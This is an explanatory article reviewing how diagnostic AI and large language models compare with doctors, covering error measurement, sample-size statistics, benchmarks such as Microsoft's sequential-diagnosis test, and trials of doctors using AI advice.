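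The AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of these errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. A study that looked only for bad advice would have missed most of them. The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every model did better than doing nothing, which matters to patients who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

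These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan; no patient was treated based on it. The software that marked the answers was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it.

### When the software passes a case on

Doctors who are unsure can ask a colleague, and software can be built to refer difficult cases to a doctor. A fair study therefore has to count referred cases separately from right and wrong diagnoses.

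Leaving out the referred cases can be very misleading. Suppose doctors read 1,000 scans and make 20 errors, 4 of them on 800 easy scans and 16 on 200 hard ones. A program refers the 200 hard scans to doctors and makes 8 errors on the rest. Its maker could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1 percent, against 2 percent for doctors. Yet on the 800 scans that both read, the program made twice as many errors. If doctors then read the 200 referred scans as well as before, the combined service makes 24 errors instead of 20. A hospital short of radiologists might still accept that, because its doctors would have only a fifth as many scans to read. But it could decide sensibly only if the study reported the referrals and their outcomes.

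Counting every referral as an error is unfair to the software, because it penalises caution. It also gives a program that refers a patient with a suspected stroke the same score as one that sends the patient home.

Referral depends on the software identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive who spoke to Knowable Magazine, wants diagnostic tools to report their confidence in each answer instead of just a yes or no. This would help only if the tools reported lower confidence when they were wrong.

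### How many cases are enough

Severe misses are rare, so a small study may include none even when the software is dangerous. If the true rate is p, the chance of no severe misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, researchers need this chance to be no more than 5 percent, which takes about 3/p cases with no severe misses. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 cases, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If researchers find no severe misses in 300 cases, they can conclude with the same confidence only that the rate is below 1 percent.

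The comparison also has to use cases in which a severe miss was possible. To show that software misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 brain haemorrhages, researchers would need 3,000 patients with a haemorrhage. At 5 percent prevalence, finding that many would take 60,000 scans.

Showing that one error rate is lower than another also takes large numbers. For two separate groups of patients, a standard approximation is:

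patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 to 4 percent takes roughly 6,700 patients in each group. Detecting a fall to 2.5 percent takes about 900 per group, and a fall to 4.5 percent takes more than 28,000.

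A paired design can reduce these numbers considerably. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5 percent of patients, software misdiagnoses 4 percent of the same patients, and 3 percent are misdiagnosed by both. About 2,350 patients would then be enough, because the shared errors cancel out and leave less random variation.

Khoruzhaya and colleagues instead planned their study to measure sensitivity to within 2 percentage points. They expected it to be about 90 percent, so they needed 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or 864, scans with bleeding. That many scans are more than enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 96 percent from one of 99 percent, but too few to establish that a program misses almost nothing.

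Researchers often want to show only that software is no worse than doctors. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this, because the study may have been too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority study, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the software may be, then test whether they can rule out anything beyond that margin. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point. Doctors misdiagnose 5.0 percent of 5,000 patients, and the software misdiagnoses 5.1 percent of another 5,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 points better to just under 1 point worse, so the software narrowly passes. With 500 patients per group and similar error rates, the interval would extend to almost 3 points worse, and the software would fail.

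Choosing the margin is partly a moral decision, and people disagree about whether AI should have to meet a stricter one. A difference of 1 percentage point means 10,000 additional errors per million patients. A single margin for all errors can also hide an increase in severe ones. If doctors make severe errors in 0.5 percent of patients, software could double that rate and stay within a 1-point margin overall. Severe errors therefore need a separate, much tighter margin.

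### More accurate and more dangerous

Software can improve its overall score while making more of the errors that matter most. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 LLMs on 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. The study included only models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial systems, and no doctors took the test.

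Before the models answered, a radiologist labelled each answer option by how dangerous it would be to choose. One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, a rare defect in the veins of the lung. Two of the wrong options would have led to different surgical care, so the radiologist labelled them high-risk. The third, an overlapping condition, would not have changed her treatment, so choosing it would be wrong but not dangerous.

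The study reports several kinds of failure, and a single answer can count towards more than one:

- A high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on it.
- An unsafe answer is a wrong answer that directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, which is a stricter test.
- A contradiction is a wrong answer that conflicts with a short explanation the radiologist had written for that question.
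- Dangerous overconfidence is a high-risk or unsafe wrong answer that the model gives consistently when it receives the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times.

If a model gave no usable answer, Wind and colleagues counted it as wrong but never as dangerous. They tested each model with the question alone and with several kinds of added text. Four of these conditions produced the following averages:

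| Average number out of 200 questions | Question alone | With text from a simple search | With a report from a multi-step search | With the radiologist's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 53.0 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 11.8 |
| High-risk errors | 24.0 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe answers | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Contradictions | 25.4 | 23.4 | 18.0 | 4.6 |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 16.0 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 3.2 |

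The multi-step search produced about four fewer wrong answers than the simple search, but one or two more high-risk errors and between four and five more cases of dangerous overconfidence. A hospital that compared only accuracy would choose the multi-step search and get more of the errors that are hardest to spot. The increase in high-risk errors is small, and Wind and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance. Accuracy and safety did improve together in the largest change, when the models received the radiologist's explanation. But the radiologist wrote it knowing the correct answer, so no hospital could expect to match that result.

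The consistency of the models' answers was a poor guide to their safety. When the models were given only the question, the average consistency score was 94.9 percent for correct answers and 87.8 percent for high-risk errors. A rule that referred only inconsistent answers to a doctor would miss many high-risk errors.

None of these counts measures how often patients are harmed. They depend on which wrong options the question writers supplied, and 62 of the 200 questions had no high-risk option. They also depend on who labelled the options. A second radiologist, working independently, labelled 69 percent of the options high-risk, compared with 33 percent for the first. Agreement was weak (kappa 0.29). The second radiologist agreed with most of the first one's high-risk labels but added many more. The comparison between conditions is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers because the same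 labels apply to every condition.

Even an observed error rate of zero is uncertain. One combination of three models gave no unsafe answers when given only the questions. But just 56 of those questions offered an unsafe option, so its true rate of unsafe answers on such questions could still be about 5 percent.

### Mistakes that models share

When given the question alone, all 34 models gave a wrong answer about the same child's brain scan, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. They all missed at least one other question too.

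Shared mistakes limit the value of a second opinion from another model. Wind and colleagues combined three large models from different companies and took the majority answer. Individually, the models got 20.1, 17.1 and 11.6 percent of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on fewer than one question in 200, but they gave the same wrong answer to 14. The majority answer was right 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for the best single model. Asking one model the same question many times and taking its most common answer also made little difference.

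Some overlap in errors is inevitable because some questions are hard for everyone. Doctors might have gotten many of the same questions wrong, and the study can't show whether they would have shared fewer errors with one another than the models did.

Part of the overlap came from what the models were given to read. The multi-step search produced one report per question, which all 34 models received. On one question about the chest, 17.6 percent of the models made a high-risk error when given the text from the simple search, and all of them did when given the report. If hospitals buy different models but connect them to the same reference source, the models could therefore all fail at once.

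An average error rate doesn't show whether different clinics would make the same mistake. A hundred doctors who each misdiagnose 5 percent of their patients will often get different cases wrong, and a colleague may catch the mistake. If their clinics all switch to one program with the same error rate, a patient with a disease it doesn't recognise may get the same wrong answer at every clinic.

Wu and colleagues had more success combining models. When one model reviewed or merged the advice of others, teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's model checking its own work. The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the contrast. In a vote on a multiple-choice question, a model with the right answer is outvoted if the other two are wrong. Most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which a reviewer can fix by adding what the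 first model left out. Even so, some of their teams did no better than the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer.

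## Does AI working alone beat doctors in direct tests?

In most recent tests where AI and doctors worked on the same written cases, the AI got more of the diagnoses right. Its lead ranges from about 3 percentage points (two patients in 76) to more than 60. The size of the lead depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose, what they let the doctors consult and how they marked the answers. AI companies have released stronger models since most of these tests.

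### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments. The one closest to practice used the records of 76 emergency patients at an American academic hospital to compare o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, with two attending physicians (doctors qualified to practise without supervision). All three read the same text at successive stages of each patient's visit. At triage, when staff decide how urgently someone needs care, the text included only the main complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note. By admission to the hospital, it included all the findings and results.

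The graders did not know whether an answer came from o1 or a doctor. They accepted diagnoses that Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes as "correct or close-to-correct".

| Exact or very close diagnoses in 76 patients | At triage | At admission |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| First physician | 42 (55.3%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Second physician | 38 (50.0%) | 53 (69.7%) |

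The Substack writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique that also appears as a letter on *Science*'s website, stresses that o1's lead shrank. By the time patients were admitted, o1 was only two patients ahead of the first physician, and the difference was not statistically significant. allenlimd concludes that o1 was narrowly better than the doctors when information was sparse and equivalent to them when all of it was available.

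A study of 76 patients is too small to support the second half of that conclusion. At admission o1 was still nine patients ahead of the second physician, compared with 13 at triage. The two physicians also differed by seven patients at admission, so a third physician might have beaten o1 or fallen well behind it.

Experts disagree about how much a lead at triage matters. allenlimd argues that no clinical decision rests on the triage list alone, because doctors still examine, test and treat the patient. But Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience at Imperial College London, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that an AI second opinion at triage could be valuable, though only after trials have shown a real benefit. A fever can be a sign of flu or sepsis, and a nurse who suspects sepsis early can get the patient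 seen sooner. The experiment can't show whether o1 would have had that effect, because nobody acted on its answers.

Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey makes a similar point about the press release, which said the AI outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He calls this too optimistic because o1 and the doctors were giving second opinions on written records. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wants to know more about the patients o1 got wrong, including 25 at triage. If they were mostly elderly people, or people who spoke little English, o1 could be less accurate for those groups than it is on average. Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse this.

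None of these critics disputes that o1 did well. Faisal calls the evaluation exemplary. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, says in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the technology is "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time". For him, the open question is how to bring it into hospitals so that it improves care.

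### Where 89 percent against 34 percent comes from

In the most quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues, the AI model o1-preview (an early release of o1) scored 89 percent and doctors scored 34 percent. The test measured management (deciding what to do next for a patient), not diagnostic accuracy.

allenlimd's main objection is that the marking rewards long answers. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points spread over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can get enough food. Unnecessary tests cost nothing. A model that lists everything a textbook mentions will collect most of the points, while a doctor who writes down the four tests worth ordering first will not, even if they are the right four. A question about antibiotics is an exception, since it gives no points for clinically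 wrong choices.

A separate experiment on choosing tests illustrates the problem. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease, o1-preview listed more than 30 items, including a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations. The list received one point out of two, the score for a "helpful" plan, though a patient who went through all of it might not have found it helpful.

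The scoring of differential diagnoses was also generous, because models and doctors got full credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on the list, however long it was. On 101 puzzle cases from a medical journal, o1-preview's first answer was correct 66.3 percent of the time, and its first ten answers included the correct one 81.2 percent of the time. A long list can help a doctor who has not thought of the right disease, which was the most common failure in the Swiss hospital study, but it is less useful to a doctor who must decide which of ten diseases to test for first.

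Long answers probably don't explain the whole gap in management scores. GPT-4, which can also write long lists, scored only 42 percent by itself on the same test, according to Xing's figures. Either o1-preview reasoned much better than GPT-4 or its lists were much more complete, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

allenlimd also objects that only the emergency experiment tested AI and doctors side by side. In the other five, Brodeur and colleagues took the doctors' scores from earlier studies. The 34 percent comes from one published in 2025. If its graders were stricter, or its volunteers less motivated, the gap would widen without o1-preview being any better. Such differences are unlikely to account for all 55 points, but nobody knows how many they do account for.

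Another worry is that the model may have seen the answers during training. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's results on cases published before and after its training data ended. They found no significant difference. Carneiro takes this as a sign that memorisation is unlikely, though not impossible.

### Diagnoses that must not be missed

On some of the tasks most obviously relevant to safety, o1-preview had no clear advantage. In one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the answers included each case's "cannot-miss" diagnoses, meaning diseases too dangerous to overlook. On this measure, o1-preview did not score significantly higher than experienced doctors, trainee doctors or GPT-4.

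On another set of diagnostic cases, o1-preview's lead over doctors with conventional resources was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Those cases have never been released, to keep them out of models' training data. In a third experiment, both the doctors and the models overestimated how likely patients were to have uncommon conditions, an error that can lead to needless tests.

The AI may well have been better on the unreleased cases. But for cannot-miss diagnoses, the study gives no good reason to think the AI was safer. Brodeur and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that the gains were not robust on either of the first two tasks.

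### A test that makes the AI ask

Brodeur and colleagues gave the facts of each case in text that someone else had put together. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test, in which doctors and AI must ask for the facts themselves. Researchers at Microsoft built it from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025.

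Each case opens with two or three sentences. One opening describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and a swollen, bleeding area around her tonsils. Antibiotics have not helped. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

An LLM called the gatekeeper has the full case file and gives out a finding only in response to a specific request. It does not interpret results or offer hints. If a participant orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied that such results were not available, which showed participants that they were on the wrong track. Invented results could also give away the diagnosis, because the gatekeeper has access to it. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none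 had revealed the diagnosis.

A second LLM, the judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because any remaining inaccuracy should make little difference to the patient's treatment. Microsoft's own physicians marked 112 of the same answers and disagreed with the judge on only five, including four where they thought the judge had been too strict.

The researchers also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one LLM plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

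In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused too narrowly on antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a blood test for toxic alcohols, for a total of $795.

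The main results from the 2025 preprint were:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel using o3, with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel using o3, no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels using o3, answers combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. The panel without a spending limit cut costs by 40 percent compared with o3 alone, but it was only 3.3 points more accurate, a gain that could be due to chance. Weaker models benefited more from the panel, and the average gain across all the models tested was 11 points. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), which covers the later published version, also reports that the underlying model matters a great deal, and adds that the panel's gains in emergency cases were limited.

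The doctors spent a moderate amount but made few correct diagnoses. Dividing cost by accuracy gives about $14,900 for each correct diagnosis by a doctor, compared with about $3,000 for the panel with a spending limit. These figures are rough because Nori and colleagues charged a flat $300 for each visit and took test prices from one American health system. They also counted only the price of each test, leaving out any pain, delay or danger, such as the risk of a biopsy.

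### How the rules held the doctors back

The 21 doctors in the preprint practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average, they spent about 12 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The most accurate doctor got 41 percent of cases right.

Nori and colleagues also told the doctors not to use search engines, LLMs or any other outside source of medical information. This was a sound rule, because the journal cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But a real doctor faced with one of these patients would look things up, and would probably refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the doctors' score as a first approximation.

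The version that *Science* published in October 2026 partly addressed this objection by letting doctors use references. Doctors scored 22.3 percent without references and 36.1 percent with them, against 83.2 percent for the AI panel, as ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports. References therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) led with the fairer comparison, describing the AI as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The earlier figures would have supported "four times". The doctors were still generalists working on cases that a hospital would normally pass to specialists.

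A less important difference is that the doctors in the preprint saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so scoring both sides on the same cases would not have helped the doctors. Most of the 56 were also published after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

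The choice of patients is a bigger limitation. All 304 have a disease worth writing up in a journal, and none is healthy or has a harmless complaint. A system that flagged a rare, serious disease in every patient would not be penalized on this benchmark, but in a general practice it would send hundreds of healthy people for scans. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms.

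The *Science* version added 325 records of emergency admissions, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that the records come from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with the patients' identities removed. On these records the AI panel scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent. The AI's 34-point lead is still very large, but it is smaller than the 47-point lead on the journal cases, mostly because the doctors did better on the emergency records. All of these patients were ill enough to need a hospital bed, so we can learn little from them about how often the system would alarm someone who could safely go home.

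According to Begeek, Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with those of the doctors there.

### Getting the story from a patient

Nori and colleagues liken the gatekeeper to an oracle. It answers every question immediately, truthfully and in medical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand the question or are ashamed of the answer. In the simulation, the patient admitted drinking hand sanitizer after one direct question. A real patient might have denied it, and then the panel would have needed other evidence, as a doctor would.

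Nori and colleagues describe two studies of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). One rated the quality of its conversations, including its empathy, which the Microsoft benchmark does not measure. The other used cases from the same journal series as Microsoft's, but gave AMIE a compact summary of each case and asked for ten possible diagnoses. Like any vignette test, the second study provides no evidence that AMIE could have obtained the same history from the patient.

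### Why another study found that AI fails

In the same month that Brodeur and colleagues published, Rao and colleagues (2026) at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, seemed to report the opposite result. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, they tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 standard vignettes and collected 16,254 responses. Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time but failed on more than 80 percent of the questions about differential diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, reported the second finding.

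Much of the contrast comes from how the answers were marked. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it was fully correct, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *large language models llms performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. If the answer key listed six possible causes of a patient's breathlessness and a model named five, including the actual cause, Rao and colleagues would record a failure, while Brodeur and colleagues would give full credit for the diagnosis.

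Both ways of marking are reasonable. The aim is to find the patient's actual disease, but a doctor who leaves a blood clot in the lung off the list may never test for it. Even if this patient has asthma, that habit will eventually hurt someone. However, a failure rate that treats a score of five out of six the same as none out of six gives little idea of how dangerous the omissions were.

Rao and colleagues also gave each model an overall score, which understates its accuracy. They plotted the model's accuracy on five kinds of question as a five-sided shape and used the shape's area as the score, with 1 as a perfect score. Area grows with the square of length, so a model that got 80 percent on every kind of question would score 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.78.

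The study cannot show that the models were worse than doctors, because it had no doctors' scores for comparison. Medical students marked the models' answers against a reference work, the MSD Manual, and doctors might also fail often if they had to name every condition on the manual's list. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers also switched off web search and reasoning, the step-by-step working that models such as o1 do before they answer. The newer models in the study were therefore not tested at their best.

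Arya Rao, the lead author, says that models perform poorly at the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information. Yet o1's lead over the two emergency physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Both findings can be true because AI can do badly at the start of a case and still do better than a doctor who has only the same few lines of text. In the emergency experiment, o1 and both doctors all did worse at triage than at admission, and the doctors scored lower than o1 at triage.

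Rao and colleagues also argue that LLMs settle too early on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. Better marking would not remove this concern. In a real emergency department, a model that settles too early could fail to request the test that would prove it wrong.

### Chest pain, one test at a time

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) looked for this kind of failure in real hospital records. It turned 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital into exercises much like Microsoft's. The model starts with the triage record and the history available on arrival. It can then request an examination, a heart tracing, blood tests or scans, each at a stated price, and must give a diagnosis within 20 steps.

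The researchers chose the visits by symptom, not by difficulty. The patients' conditions ranged from heart attacks to acid reflux and strained muscles, and the most common discharge diagnosis was "chest pain". But all the patients were admitted, so the exercise leaves out people the emergency doctors sent home.

Unlike Microsoft's gatekeeper, the program gives out only real results. If the model orders a test the hospital never did, the program reports that no result exists and still charges for the test. This avoids invented evidence, but it penalises a model for ordering reasonable tests that the hospital's doctors did not order. It also reveals which tests those doctors thought unnecessary.

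The researchers ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 of the visits. Stronger commercial models exist. Even the most accurate of the ten, Qwen3.8-27B, was right only about half the time. In 139 of the visits, the patient had a condition that needed urgent treatment, such as a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or a tear in the aorta. The models missed between 24 and 45 percent of these conditions. The slightly less accurate Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was safer than Qwen3.8-27B, missing 24.5 percent of the urgent conditions compared with 30.2 percent.

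To find out why, Wu, Yang and colleagues also gave each model the opening information alone, and then the complete record at once. Every model did much better with the complete record. When the models had to choose their own tests, most achieved only between two-fifths and four-fifths of that improvement. Poor test choices therefore explained some of the errors, but not all. In 45 percent of the cases that a model got wrong while choosing its own tests, it was also wrong when given the complete record.

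Often the model based its conclusion on one result, much as Rao and colleagues feared. Troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, can take hours to rise, so doctors measure it repeatedly. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically checked about one of the three available troponin results. Some also treated a normal troponin as proof that the heart was fine, or did not order the scan that would have shown a clot in the lungs or a torn aorta.

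Three of the ten models had extra medical training. They did no better than the best general models of similar size, and they were more likely to keep ordering a test after being told that no result existed. When Hulu-Med, one of the three, ran out of steps, two-thirds of its steps had been repeat orders of this kind. Giving models the image of the heart tracing as well as its written report barely changed their scores.

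Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, then did the same exercise. After removing poor-quality answers, the researchers compared the physicians' answers with the models' results on 307 visits. The table shows three of the nine models in that comparison.

| Results on 307 visits | Average score (1 to 5) | Urgent conditions missed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.41 | 24.8% | $105 |
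| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.21 | 22.4% | $379 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.68 | 49.6% | $123 |
| Four physicians | 2.70 | 33.6% | $613 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean a free model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers was more accurate than emergency doctors, at about a sixth of the cost. The safety result is less certain. The percentages imply that 125 patients had an urgent condition, and that the doctors missed 42 of these cases and Qwen3.8-27B missed 31. That difference could easily be due to chance. Five of the nine models missed fewer urgent conditions than the doctors, and four missed more.

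The doctors were also a weak baseline. They read machine translations of American records, each doctor saw different patients, and their individual miss rates ran from 25.6 to 50 percent. The answers that the researchers removed included some that doctors had submitted in under 30 seconds or without requesting any examination, so at least some of them may not have taken the exercise as seriously as their normal work. Wu, Yang and colleagues call the comparison a first step and plan a larger one in which doctors from several hospitals work on the same cases in their own language.

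The reference standard was the discharge diagnoses made by the doctors who had treated these patients, so those diagnoses counted as correct in every case. The test therefore did not compare the accuracy of the models or the Hangzhou physicians with that of the treating doctors.

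## Does a doctor with AI make fewer errors?

Doctors with AI often make fewer errors, but the improvement is usually smaller than you would expect from the AI's own score. On written cases, doctors who consult an LLM tend to do as well as or better than doctors who don't, yet they often score below the LLM working alone. In breast screening, radiologists with AI support find more cancers. There is much less evidence that patients end up healthier.

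### Why the AI's own score is not enough

AI corrects a diagnosis when a doctor who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and causes an error when a doctor who would have been right accepts wrong advice. Whether doctors make fewer errors with AI therefore depends on how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor and a program separately diagnose the same 100 patients:

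| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 64 | 6 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

Alone, the doctor gets 70 right and the program gets 88. Now the doctor sees the program's answers before deciding. If the doctor accepts two-thirds of the correct advice and resists two-thirds of the wrong advice, the number of correct diagnoses is:

64 + (24 × 2/3) + (6 × 2/3) = 64 + 16 + 4 = 84

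The program gets 88 right however the doctor uses its advice. A doctor who accepted correct advice in only 3 of the 24 cases and resisted wrong advice in only 2 of the 6 would get 69 right, fewer than when working alone. A doctor who always knew when to trust the program would get 94 right, more than the program itself.

With the software, the doctor diagnoses 84 patients correctly, 14 more than they would alone. But they also misdiagnose two patients whom they would have diagnosed correctly without it, so the software harms those two.

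### Four trials on written cases

Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial is now mostly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4, which is several generations old. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. Sánchez notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but tested neither explanation.

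Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases to test whether changing how doctors work with AI would help. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and criticise the diagnoses in both. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first.

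*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

The fourth trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based product certified for medical use in the European Union. Johannes Knitza and colleagues asked 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three published cases with or without the product. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes their preprint.

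| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (mean score) | 75% | 85% if AI went first, 82% if second | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (correct diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Knitza and colleagues (first diagnosis correct) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Everett and colleagues had no separate group working without AI. Their 75 percent comes from the answers doctors gave before consulting the AI, so some of those doctors' later improvement may come from thinking about the case twice. Thinking twice can't explain the 85 percent scored by the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first. When doctors consulted the AI as a second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

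The kidney trial found the largest gain, but its doctors without AI had no reference sources to consult, which made the comparison easier for the AI than in Goh's trial. Doctors who saw GPT-5's advice corrected only 85 (48 percent) of the 178 answers that they had first got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. Wrong advice led them to change just one of 69 right answers to a wrong one, but the 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the figure doesn't measure how often these doctors resisted wrong advice.

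Prof. Valmed was right about a third of the time, no more often than the doctors, so it had little correct advice to offer them. Doctors using it averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others. The time saved could be valuable in a busy clinic, but with only about 120 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points. After doctors saw the AI's output, their confidence also rose more than their accuracy. Their average confidence went from 39 to 57 percent, while the share of their answers that were right went from 22 to 33 percent.

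*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that medical students using an LLM did better than the LLM alone and much better than students using conventional resources. The students with the LLM spent 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those using conventional resources. They may have used the extra time to check the LLM's suggestions, though the trial did not test this.

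### Wrong advice with convincing sources

Doctors over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice from it that they would have rejected, or never considered, when working alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance in 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

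The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5 percent of the time. The doctors took CORA's advice in 64.3 percent of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6 percent of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The invented example of 100 patients uses rounded versions of these percentages.

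The doctors were much worse at resisting wrong advice when they thought the sources supported it. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they saw support. Citations were also useful, so telling doctors to ignore them would be a poor remedy. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support for CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise.

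These comparisons don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing and unconvincing sources, and a doctor already drawn to CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The comparisons also include few cases.

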